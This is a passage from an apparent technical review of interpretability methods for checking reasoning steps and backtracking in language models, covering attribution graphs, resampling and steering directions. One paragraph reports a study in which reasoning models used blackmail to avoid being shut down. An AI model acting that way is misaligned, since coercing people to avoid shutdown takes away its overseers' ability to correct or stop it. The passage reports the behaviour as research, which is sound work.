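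The transcoders cannot be reused on a model of another size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers instead of 32, and its vectors are twice as long. With the same number of features per layer, its transcoders would have about 172 billion weights, and training them on the same amount of text would take about 23,000 GPU-hours. The error detector could not be reused either, because it uses a separate count of active features for each layer.

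A trained dictionary may still be a useful starting point for training a new one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a mapping from one model's residual stream to another's, consisting of a matrix multiplication plus a constant. They used it to convert the weights of a small model's autoencoder to fit a larger model. Starting from the converted weights could reduce the compute needed to train the larger model's autoencoder by 50%.

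The method should be harder to apply to transcoders. Two models can represent the same concepts in their residual streams but compute them in different layers, and a converted transcoder would imitate the small model's MLP rather than the large one's. Training could start from the converted transcoder, but this might save less training than it does for autoencoders.

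## Why search and backtracking make steps hard to verify

CRV gives each reasoning step one of two verdicts, correct or incorrect. Those are enough when a model goes straight from a problem to an answer, but a reasoning model may try one approach, find that it fails and go back to try another. In this invented example, a model has to solve x² − 2x − 24 = 0:

1. I need two numbers whose product is −24 and whose sum is −2.
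2. Try 6 and −4. Their product is −24.
3. So x² − 2x − 24 = (x + 6)(x − 4).
4. The solutions are x = −6 and x = 4.
5. Check x = 4: 16 − 8 − 24 = −16, which isn't 0.
6. Wait, 6 and −4 add up to 2, not −2. Going back, −6 and 4 have the right product and the right sum.
7. So x² − 2x − 24 = (x − 6)(x + 4), and the solutions are x = 6 and x = −4.

### Correct, useful or repaired

The final answer is right, but the verdict on each step depends on the question:

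| Step | Is it true? | Does it follow from earlier steps? | Does the final solution need it? | What happens to it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| 2 | Yes | Yes, as a guess | No | Abandoned in step 6 |
| 3 | No | No | No | Repaired in step 7 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Repaired in step 7 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Leads to step 6 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

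Step 2 picks the wrong pair of numbers but contains no false statement. Step 4 is wrong, although the model reasoned correctly from step 3. A tidy solution would omit step 5, but without it the model might have stopped at step 4 and given the wrong answer. The mistake in step 3 may also have helped, because the failed check led the model to examine the signs.

Labeling steps by their continuations would give yet another result. If this model nearly always checks its solutions, it will reach the right answer almost as often from step 3 as from step 1, so step 3 will look harmless.

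The right label for step 3 depends on the purpose. Someone looking for where the model went wrong wants to find that step, while someone who only needs a reliable answer can ignore it. A system that stopped the model at the first incorrect step would cut off a solution that was about to succeed.

### What CRV's labels leave out

Zhao and colleagues avoided these questions by choosing a model that works straight through a problem and cutting off each solution after its first incorrect step. In the example, this rule would keep steps 1 to 3 and discard the check, the return and the correct factorisation. CRV's detector was therefore trained on no examples of a model recovering from an error, unless the labelling missed an earlier error.

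They illustrate the need for the rule with the expression not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False)), which is false. In its second step, Llama dropped a pair of brackets, so that "not" applied only to the first half, and then wrote "not False = True" and "True or True = True". Both statements are valid, but they belong to a different expression, and Llama's final answer was wrong. Leaving such steps out is reasonable for a model that never notices its mistake.

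The human check of the labels shows how hard these steps are to judge. The 84.1% agreement between people and the model judge gave a kappa of only 0.26, which comes from the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, and the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With these figures, chance alone would give about 78.5% agreement (*p*ₑ ≈ 0.785). If people and the judge marked the same number of steps as incorrect, each marked about 12%, and the judge agreed with only about a third of the people's "incorrect" labels. By the same calculation, two human annotators agreed on about half of each other's "incorrect" labels. Cutting the steps after an initial error removed most of the disputes, but most steps in a reasoning model's chain of thought may come after an error.

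The rule also creates a problem when applying the trained detector to a model that backtracks. In CRV's data, a correct step never comes after an error, while the text up to the end of an incorrect step always contains one. The detector could therefore learn to recognise text that contains an error instead of a step that is wrong. In the example, step 7 is correct but comes after two false statements, so such a detector might flag it. CRV's detector cannot rely solely on errors in the text, because it also worked on arithmetic with graphs from before the step. Testing it on labelled recoveries would show how much it relies on them.

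### A search is longer than one token

Even with perfect labels, a second problem would remain because an attribution graph explains one token, while a search runs through hundreds or thousands. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) argues that methods that analyze a single pass through the network are too fine-grained for models that read their own earlier output.

The software that runs a model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose that in step 2 the model gave "6" a probability of 55% and "−6" a probability of 40%. A graph can help explain both probabilities, but not which token was picked, because the pick was random. Once "6" is in the text, it is a fixed part of the model's input in every later graph.

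A graph for the word "Wait" might lead back to "−16" in step 5. To explain why the model wrote "−16", a researcher would need another graph, and then others for the tokens in steps 2 to 4. In principle, the researcher could join these graphs wherever the output of one is an input to the next. But the responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and at the speed estimated earlier, graphing every token in a response of that length would take more than a day on one GPU. The unexplained share of the influence would also grow with each graph in the chain. If half the influence in each graph leads back to error nodes, only about an eighth is still explained after three graphs.

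Backtracking is also hard to verify because it depends on where the model attends. In step 6, the model returns to the conditions in step 1, so it has to attend to them more than to the false statements in between. Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so a graph could show that information came from step 1 but not why the model returned there.

Attention seems to matter in long chains of thought. Bogdan and colleagues found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, attend mostly to a few earlier sentences. These tend to be sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check a result, while ordinary calculations get little attention from these heads. Switching off receiver heads reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads. But a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, so the comparison between kinds of sentence is less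 certain.

### When software runs the search

In some systems, a program runs the search outside the chain of thought. It either has the model write many separate solutions and picks one, or keeps a tree of partial solutions and decides which to extend. Any backtracking then appears in the program's log. The model usually doesn't read the failed branches while it works on a new one, so each branch resembles the straightforward solutions in the CRV experiments. A detector could check the steps of each branch separately, although the number of graphs would grow with the number of branches.

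Replacing search within a model's written reasoning with many separate attempts can help or harm performance. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Some models learned from written records of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it succeeds or reaches a dead end and then goes back to the last choice. Others learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the second group wrote many separate attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, separate attempts did better on Countdown and written search did better on Sudoku.

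Written search also contains correct steps that don't lead to a solution. A Countdown player with the numbers 25 and 8 may subtract to get 17 and later find that no path from there reaches the target. The subtraction was correct and a proper move in a systematic search. Qin and colleagues count the dead end as a mistake, which makes sense for measuring efficiency but not for judging arithmetic.

A written search may also omit some of what the model considered. In another experiment, the researchers shortened the training records for Countdown by leaving out one step of the search. The resulting model did about as well as the one that made separate attempts, which suggests that it could look a step ahead without writing that step down. A checker that examines only written steps would miss a mistake in an unwritten one.

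### Tracing influence between written steps

Several methods set aside the model's features and measure how written steps affect each other. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this by deletion. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence or other unit at a time and runs the model over the remaining text. It records how the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit changes. It then fits a linear model for each unit *t*:

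score of *t* = *γ*ₜ + the sum of *β*ₛₜ over all earlier units *s* that are present

Here *γ*ₜ is a constant and *β*ₛₜ is the influence of unit *s* on unit *t*. If deleting step 5 from the example lowered the score of step 6 from −0.4 to −1.9, the influence of step 5 on step 6 would be 1.5.

AttriCoT needs one pass through the model for each unit, including those in the question, and generates no new text. The researchers tested it on four reasoning models and five datasets. They deleted the units that each method ranked most influential and measured how far the log probability of later text fell. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 cases than its closest competitor, a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to one sentence at a time. On GSM8K, it led by 3% to 19%. The test probably favors AttriCoT because it resembles AttriCoT's own procedure.

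The results also show that the question's influence was high at the start of the response, fell, and then rose again in the second half. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking their answers against the question at that point, but they have yet to confirm it.

Deletion works less well if a model repeats itself, because removing one of two similar sentences may change little. AttriCoT can also delete pairs of units, but this improved the results only slightly. The method could show that step 5 led to "Wait" but not which features detected the failed check, because it does not examine the model's internal mechanisms.

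Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through several steps using graphs whose nodes are written tokens or sentences instead of features. Their method, CAGE, uses an existing technique to score how much each earlier sentence affected a new one, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then calculates total influence by summing over direct and indirect routes, the same sum that ranks the nodes in a graph of transcoder features. Suppose an answer gets 0.8 of its influence from an intermediate sentence and 0.2 from a fact in the question, and the intermediate sentence depends equally on that fact and a second one. The first fact has a total influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the second has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A method that counts only direct influence would give the second fact a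 score of 0.

The amount of computation depends on the scoring technique. Techniques that blank out whole sentences can work with about one pass per sentence, while integrated gradients, a technique based on small changes to the input, took 20 gradient calculations for each token. The last step is a single matrix inversion, which adds little computation.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. CAGE spread credit across the relevant sentences better than direct influence did in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. In tests that removed the most influential parts of the prompt, it outperformed direct influence in all 120 comparisons, but by smaller margins.

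CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which is a drawback for backtracking. In the example, the wrong solutions in step 4 probably make the right ones in step 7 less likely, but CAGE would record no influence. When the researchers kept negative scores, the totals became very large and changed sign from step to step. They describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

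### Rewriting the rest of the solution

AttriCoT and CAGE analyse the text that a model happened to write. To find out whether a step changed the outcome, researchers can have the model rewrite the solution from that point on. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from just before each sentence. They kept those in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, and compared the final answers with those that followed the original sentence:

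importance = Σ *p*(answer without the sentence) × log [*p*(answer without) / *p*(answer with)]

The sum is over all possible answers. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% of the time with a sentence and 40% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75, using natural logarithms. A sentence that doesn't change the answer probabilities has an importance of 0.

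The researchers applied this to 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking, mattered more than calculations. Calculations had looked more important when the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer immediately. A calculation can settle the answer, but an earlier choice of plan may have made that calculation inevitable.

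One of the 20 responses shows a real recovery. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. That chance rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model started to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 bits, noticed the conflict with its first answer and rechecked its work. It did not explain until sentence 66 that the leading zero of the first digit does not count.

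CRV's truncation rule would have discarded nearly all of this. The forced-answer test also missed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence began. When the researchers blocked attention to individual sentences, they found that the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer was linked to both the later discovery of the conflict and the final explanation. The wrong answer therefore kept affecting the solution long after the model had begun to correct it.

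Backtracking also makes these experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the check in step 5 of the invented example, the model may write another check two sentences later, making the removed step seem unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling again whenever similar content reappears. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed to eliminate its content, and they measure the sentence's effect only in continuations where that content never appears.

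They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. Statements about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. The same approach could distinguish an unlucky mistake from a persistent one. If the model in the example kept returning to 6 and −4, an unlucky draw in step 2 would not fully explain the mistake.

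Inserting a sentence written by a person is a poor substitute for resampling. In the same study, such insertions changed the models' decisions very little, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself in that context could reduce the rate of blackmail by up to 100%. The models often ignored or quickly overrode the inserted text. Planting an error to see whether a model will correct it may therefore give a misleading result.

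Macar and colleagues also found that some wrong answers can't be traced to a single wrong step. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each response into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the response, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. The wrong answers may therefore result partly from the model not backtracking, which a detector that scores existing steps cannot flag.

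Resampling takes a lot of computation, and Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. The table gives estimates for a response of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the average in *Thought Anchors*, from an 8-billion-parameter model. The estimates leave out the length of the question and the extra attention computation for long texts.

| Method, applied to every sentence | Operations (estimated) |
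|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Resampling, 100 continuations per sentence | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| CRV, one graph per sentence | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

Resampling would produce about 30 million tokens, as much text as 7,200 full responses. It could take longer than building the graphs, even though it needs fewer operations, because the model has to generate the tokens one at a time. Resampling can show that the solution recovered because of sentence 13, but not which features caused the model to write that sentence.

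### Choosing which steps to trace

Attribution graphs take so many resources to produce that a researcher would want to trace only some of the steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many steps matter. The researchers studied answers to graduate-level science questions by three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method, CoT2Graph, uses a language model to judge how each step depends on every earlier one, and merges steps that repeat the same content. A second model marks redundant steps. The method then looks for the shortest path through the remaining steps that respects their dependencies.

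If a response has 100 steps, of which 90 remain after merging and 40 are on the shortest path, then 10% count as exploration or verification and 50% as structural inefficiency. The averages were 6.6% and 49.0%, and both rose with length:

| Length of response | Exploration or verification | Structural inefficiency | Remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.0% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| Middle third | 1.5% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
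| Longest third | 19.2% | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| All | 6.6% | 49.0% | 44.4% |

These names can mislead, because "exploration" covers only repeated steps and would exclude a failed attempt that repeats nothing. In the invented example, steps 3 to 5 would probably count as inefficiency if the judge considered them redundant, even though the check in step 5 saved the solution. The figures do not show that the models could have found their answers without the extra steps. They also depend on the judgements of two language models, although Banfi and colleagues report 85.3% agreement with human labels on a sample of 95 dependencies.

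If a 200-step response resembled the longest third of responses, about 16 steps would remain, so a researcher who wants to explain the final answer could build about 16 graphs instead of 200. Finding those steps would mean judging up to 19,900 pairs of steps. This should still take much less computation than building the other graphs, provided that each judgement requires only a short text.

The discarded steps may be the most interesting to someone looking for mistakes, but the structure of the text gives little help in finding them. A classifier that used only this structure recognised about two-thirds of the redundant steps, but fewer than 8% of those containing an error such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on how steps relate to each other, while most errors lie within a single step.

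Resampling can identify better tokens to trace. In the base-16 problem, a researcher might trace one token in sentences 6 to 12, where the chance of success was falling, and another at the start of sentence 13, where the model changed its approach. Two or three graphs would take little compute compared with the resampling needed to find those tokens, and they might show which features were active when the model backtracked.

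## What has been found inside models that backtrack

Since 2025, several groups have looked for what inside a model causes it to backtrack. Most start from words such as "Wait", which often begin a backtrack and are easy to find in the text.

### A direction the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, with the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models over this text and recorded the residual stream at layer 10. For each model, they calculated the difference between two averages:

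*v* = average activation shortly before a backtrack − average activation over all the sampled text

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence. To test the direction *v*, the researchers steered a model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it generated text. They measured the effect by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm".

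Steering the reasoning model with a direction from the base model's activations increased backtracking about as much as steering it with a direction from its own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, but neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that reasoning training taught the model to use it.

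It is unclear what the direction represents. The base model's direction barely favours backtracking words when multiplied by the matrix that produces the logits, so it does not simply raise the score of "Wait". Directions from later layers do favour these words, but are less effective for steering.

The same direction leads to backtracking in one model but not in the other, so knowing that an internal feature is active is not always enough to predict what a model will do. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in the CRV experiments, comes from the same base model and may also have the direction without using it to backtrack.

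The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking, because it is present to some degree throughout the text, sometimes without a backtrack, and some backtracks happen without it. Steering with it induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not small ones, so the researchers suspect that the direction is one of several signals that combine to cause it. The direction had a much larger effect than five alternatives, including random noise and a direction for ordinary deduction, although noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. Counting words is also a rough measure of backtracking, since about 83% of the sentences it picked out were real backtracks when the researchers checked them.

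### Learning only what reasoning training changed

A steering direction shows that a signal can cause backtracking, but not which parts of the model produce the signal or respond to it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes a way to trace some of those parts. An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce everything an MLP does. A transcoder adapter, *T*, learns only the difference between the base model's MLP and the same MLP after reasoning training:

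MLP_base(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ MLP_reasoning(*x*)

The base model's MLP stays fixed and runs alongside the adapter, while attention and everything else come from the reasoning model. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers.

The difference was much simpler than the whole computation. In the most closely studied adapter, an average of 1.4 features per layer were active on each token, compared with up to 128 in CRV's transcoders. The adapter has about 1.6 billion weights and trained on about 380 million tokens, so training its own weights would take only about 2 GPU-hours by the six-operations rule. Running the two 7-billion-parameter models during training might add 15 more, since the loss compares their outputs and internal states. The total is far below the estimated 4,600 GPU-hours for CRV's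 transcoders, although much of the reduction comes from using about a hundredth as many tokens. An adapter also does not explain the base model's computation.

The adapters' most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's only 9–14% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs. Retraining the hybrid's full MLPs on the same kind of data lowered its rate only to 8.5%, so the densest adapter was close to the best that could be expected from that data.

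The model with an adapter can also write whole solutions without error nodes to correct it. Adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training, while the hybrid showed little sign of reasoning. With the adapter used for the graphs, however, about 8.3% of responses broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% of the reasoning model's.

### The graph behind one "Wait"

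The researchers used this adapter to trace a backtrack in a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly found the bases 21 and 49 and written that their sum is 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait".

The largest contributions in the graph came from features that directly promote words such as "Wait". These hesitation features depended on very few other adapter features. Some of their input came from "template features", which activate on the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a prompt, such as the start of the user's turn. The rest came from the base model's processing of the text. Earlier uses of backtracking words also raised the score of "Wait", perhaps because the model tends to repeat patterns in its text.

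The researchers also report that the proposed answer, 70, made no meaningful contribution, and that the graph contained no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar, including one in which a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model.

If the model had written "Wait" because it had tested 70 and found a problem, the number should have affected whether it wrote the word. Here there was no problem to find. Someone using this graph to verify the solution would learn that the model was inclined to write "Wait" at this point, but not whether the sum was right.

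The missing check could still exist somewhere the graph does not cover. The adapter's features represent only changes to the MLPs, so the base model's own features do not appear as nodes. *circuit-tracer*, the tool used to build the graph, freezes attention, so a check that changed where the model attended would probably be missing too.

To test the explanation, they selected every feature with a hesitation word among its ten most promoted tokens, and every feature that was active mainly at a fixed place in the prompt template. This gave 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, about 2.4% of the total. They removed these from the full adapter, and separately added them to the hybrid model:

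| Model | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Full adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Features chosen for promoting "wait" unsurprisingly do promote it, so the more informative result is that the two groups had a much larger effect together than either had alone, as the graph suggested.

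Removing both groups shortened responses by more than half but left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of 30 hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Much of the hesitation therefore seems to have had no effect on the answer, though some may have helped on the hardest problems.

### Returning to the same answer

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found the same kind of redundancy in three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters. They looked at answer proposals, sentences in which a model gives an answer and could plausibly stop. The models made about eight proposals per response across about 9,400 responses to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. But about 87% of the responses contained only one distinct answer, which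 the models proposed 4.7 to 8.6 times on average.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know what determines whether a model stops or continues after a proposal. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed 52–62% of the proposals that came before the last one, but less than 2% of last proposals.

They suspected that it depends on confidence. After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the digits that the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. They then computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence proposals from those for high-confidence ones. For comparison, they made a commitment direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals.

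The table shows how far each direction could move the model, measured as the gap between the effects of adding and subtracting it.

| Model | Probability of a backtracking word: confidence direction | Probability of a backtracking word: commitment direction | Stated confidence, 0–9: confidence direction | Stated confidence, 0–9: commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 59 points | 56 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
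| Qwen3 32B | 65 points | 64 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74 points | 81 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as a direction made to control it, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The confidence and commitment directions were almost perpendicular near the layers where confidence steering worked best.

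Confidence tends to rise during a response, so the direction might have measured position instead. To test this, the researchers chose high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions. The direction computed from these proposals kept about 89% of the effect on backtracking. When the researchers added the confidence direction continuously after an earlier proposal, the models made about four fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Adding it from the beginning reduced accuracy more. Olmo's accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

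*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) gives separate evidence, from Qwen3-8B, that backtracking is linked to confidence. The study used conversations in which the model has to guess a hidden rule for editing a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and the user replies with +1 or −1. It took the first paragraph the model wrote after discovering the rule and found the direction in which activations differed before and after the text satisfied that rule, with the earlier activations at the low end. On competition maths, the model's activations moved sharply towards the low end just before it backtracked. Steering towards the low end increased backtracking, and steering the other way reduced it. Since the direction came from a guessing game and not from examples of backtracking, it probably reflects something more general about whether the model is on the right track.

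### Is a backtrack evidence of an error?

Low confidence is a reason to check an answer, but it does not mean the model has found a mistake. In most of the responses Cheng and colleagues studied, the models rechecked their work and reached the same answer. Some of these rechecks may have corrected an intermediate step, and the count leaves out backtracks between proposed answers. Even so, a verifier that treated every "Wait" after an answer as a sign of error would raise many false alarms.

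*Oops, Wait (2026)* separates two uses of "wait" by tracking the probability of the model's answer, which often jumps at some point in the response. Before the jump, the model usually uses "wait" to extend or reconsider its reasoning. After the jump, it has generally reached its answer and is double-checking or summarising.

Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to choose a particular word from lists, which raised that word's position on their confidence direction. When asked to use the word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as they did when steered towards high confidence. Other words did not have this effect. A high reading could come from a word the model was trained to choose instead of a sound solution.

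Low confidence does not always lead to backtracking. Cheng and colleagues saw models give up with phrases such as "Given how much time I have spent" and settle on an answer without sounding confident in it. The correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.21 in correct responses but only 0.01 in incorrect ones. In Olmo and Qwen, the confidence direction tracked stopping better than stated confidence did, but in the DeepSeek model it did not track stopping at all. The researchers also caution that steering can show what a direction is able to do but does not measure how much the model normally relies on it.

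Conversely, a model can correct an error without backtracking in its text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3+4=6 into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. On GSM8K problems, three models from DeepSeek reached a wrong conclusion in their chain of thought but then gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

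Silent recovery still occurred when Phan and colleagues hid the question. They did this to prevent the models from ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again when writing the final answer, which is one explanation for the recovery. But silent recovery may be mostly a response to inserted text, because in the models' own unaltered reasoning, a right answer followed a wrong conclusion in at most 1.9% of cases.

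A direction computed from the difference between silent recoveries and ordinary correct answers promotes words such as "Wait" and "Nope". Adding it helped models find mistakes in other solutions, and on one benchmark it raised accuracy on solutions containing an error by about 5 percentage points. This is closer to verification than only making a model hesitate, because the test had known errors to find. But adding the direction sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions.

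The pattern of backtracks in a response may be more useful than any single backtrack. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 Qwen3-8B responses to competition maths problems. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with a right answer, while incorrect responses more often had serious backtracks that continued and clustered late. This pattern could help a system decide when to stop a response, without transcoders. The link is only a correlation, however, and harder problems might cause both the late backtracking and the wrong answers.

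### Search without written steps

Latent reasoning models do extra computation on their internal vectors before they answer, instead of writing a chain of thought. If such a model searches through possible solutions, it leaves no text to check, but researchers can try to decode the vectors.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its vectors through the same four layers repeatedly. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions with four options, each in 25 different orders, and ran the repeated layers 30 times. After each repetition, they passed the vectors through the model's final layers to see which answer it would give if it stopped there.

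A case counted as a backtrack when one answer led for at least three repetitions, and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. When asked what starfish are, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a backtrack, and 52% of backtracks ended on the correct answer. The 34% is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at about 18%, which is worse than guessing. Either way, nearly half the backtracks ended on a wrong answer, so a backtrack is weak evidence that the final answer is right.

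The decoded answers also depend on how researchers read the vectors. *Latent Chain-of-Thought? (2025)* compares two methods for Huginn. One converts a vector directly into scores for tokens, and the other first runs it through the final layers, as Cui and Ye did. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens (2026)* reports that, with the direct method, the top token during the repeated layers matched the token the model eventually wrote at only 15–25% of positions, compared with 63% at the end of the final layers. The final layers therefore help produce a readable answer. Cui and Ye's method shows what the model would answer at each point, but not whether the next repetition uses that answer.

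Interventions can test more directly whether latent models search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal (2026)* changed the connections at a chosen depth in graph puzzles and transplanted latent states between the original and altered puzzles. In one of three model designs, the effects on the answer suggested a "soft" forward search. The evidence was less clear in a second design, and the third served as a control. The experiment provides causal evidence that some latent models search, but it does not show them rejecting a path and going back.

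Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to recover whole solutions. They studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that train a model to feed its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. The models were small, based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and took six of these latent steps per problem.

The first finding was that, on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by exploring many paths at once during the latent steps. If the steps are unnecessary, an apparent search within them cannot explain the model's success.

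Arithmetic word problems did require latent steps. For these, Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each latent vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched these tokens for the numbers in a known solution, working backwards from the answer. They allowed numbers from the question as inputs to each calculation. They found a complete solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems and 24–36% of incorrectly answered ones. When they searched for five random solutions from other problems, they found at least one only 2–8% of the time.

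They then tried to decode solutions without knowing them in advance. They took the top number in each latent vector as the result of a calculation and listed the operations that could have produced it. To test a candidate such as 10 × 3 = 30, they changed the 10 or the 3 in the question and checked whether the 30 changed as expected. With the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could decode a solution for 93% of correctly answered problems if each calculation had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. Decoding succeeded much less often when the answer was wrong, so successful decoding could be a sign that the answer is correct.

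A decoded solution can still be wrong. The tests show that a number changes with the question as the result of a particular calculation would, but that calculation may be the wrong one for the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses the decoded steps to reach its answer. Both training methods teach models to imitate written solutions, so models that develop latent reasoning in other ways may be harder to decode.

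### Why a trigger is not a verification

Finding every feature that made a model write "Wait" after the failed check in the earlier quadratic example would explain why it went back, but would not show whether its next attempt was right. The model might return to the conditions and choose −8 and 3, which have the right product but the wrong sum. It might also make a mistake in the check and abandon a correct solution. The same features could produce "Wait" in all these cases.

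In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) show that more reconsideration does not necessarily lead to better answers. They studied the same reasoning model as Ward and colleagues, using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together. From 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Steering with some of these features made the model start again, express doubt or conclude its answer.

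They then amplified four of the features, one at a time, on 100 maths problems, 81 of which the model had originally solved. Each feature made the model's responses longer, by 21–45%. Three of the features each left the model solving between 79 and 84 problems, but the fourth reduced the number to 61.

Researchers could test whether a trigger responds to errors by comparing pairs of solutions that are identical except that one contains a mistake. If the features behind "Wait" are equally active in both, they are not responding to the mistake. If they are more active in the faulty solution, the backtrack is some evidence of an error. The researchers would still have to check whether the model was right to abandon its old line of reasoning and whether the new one is sound.
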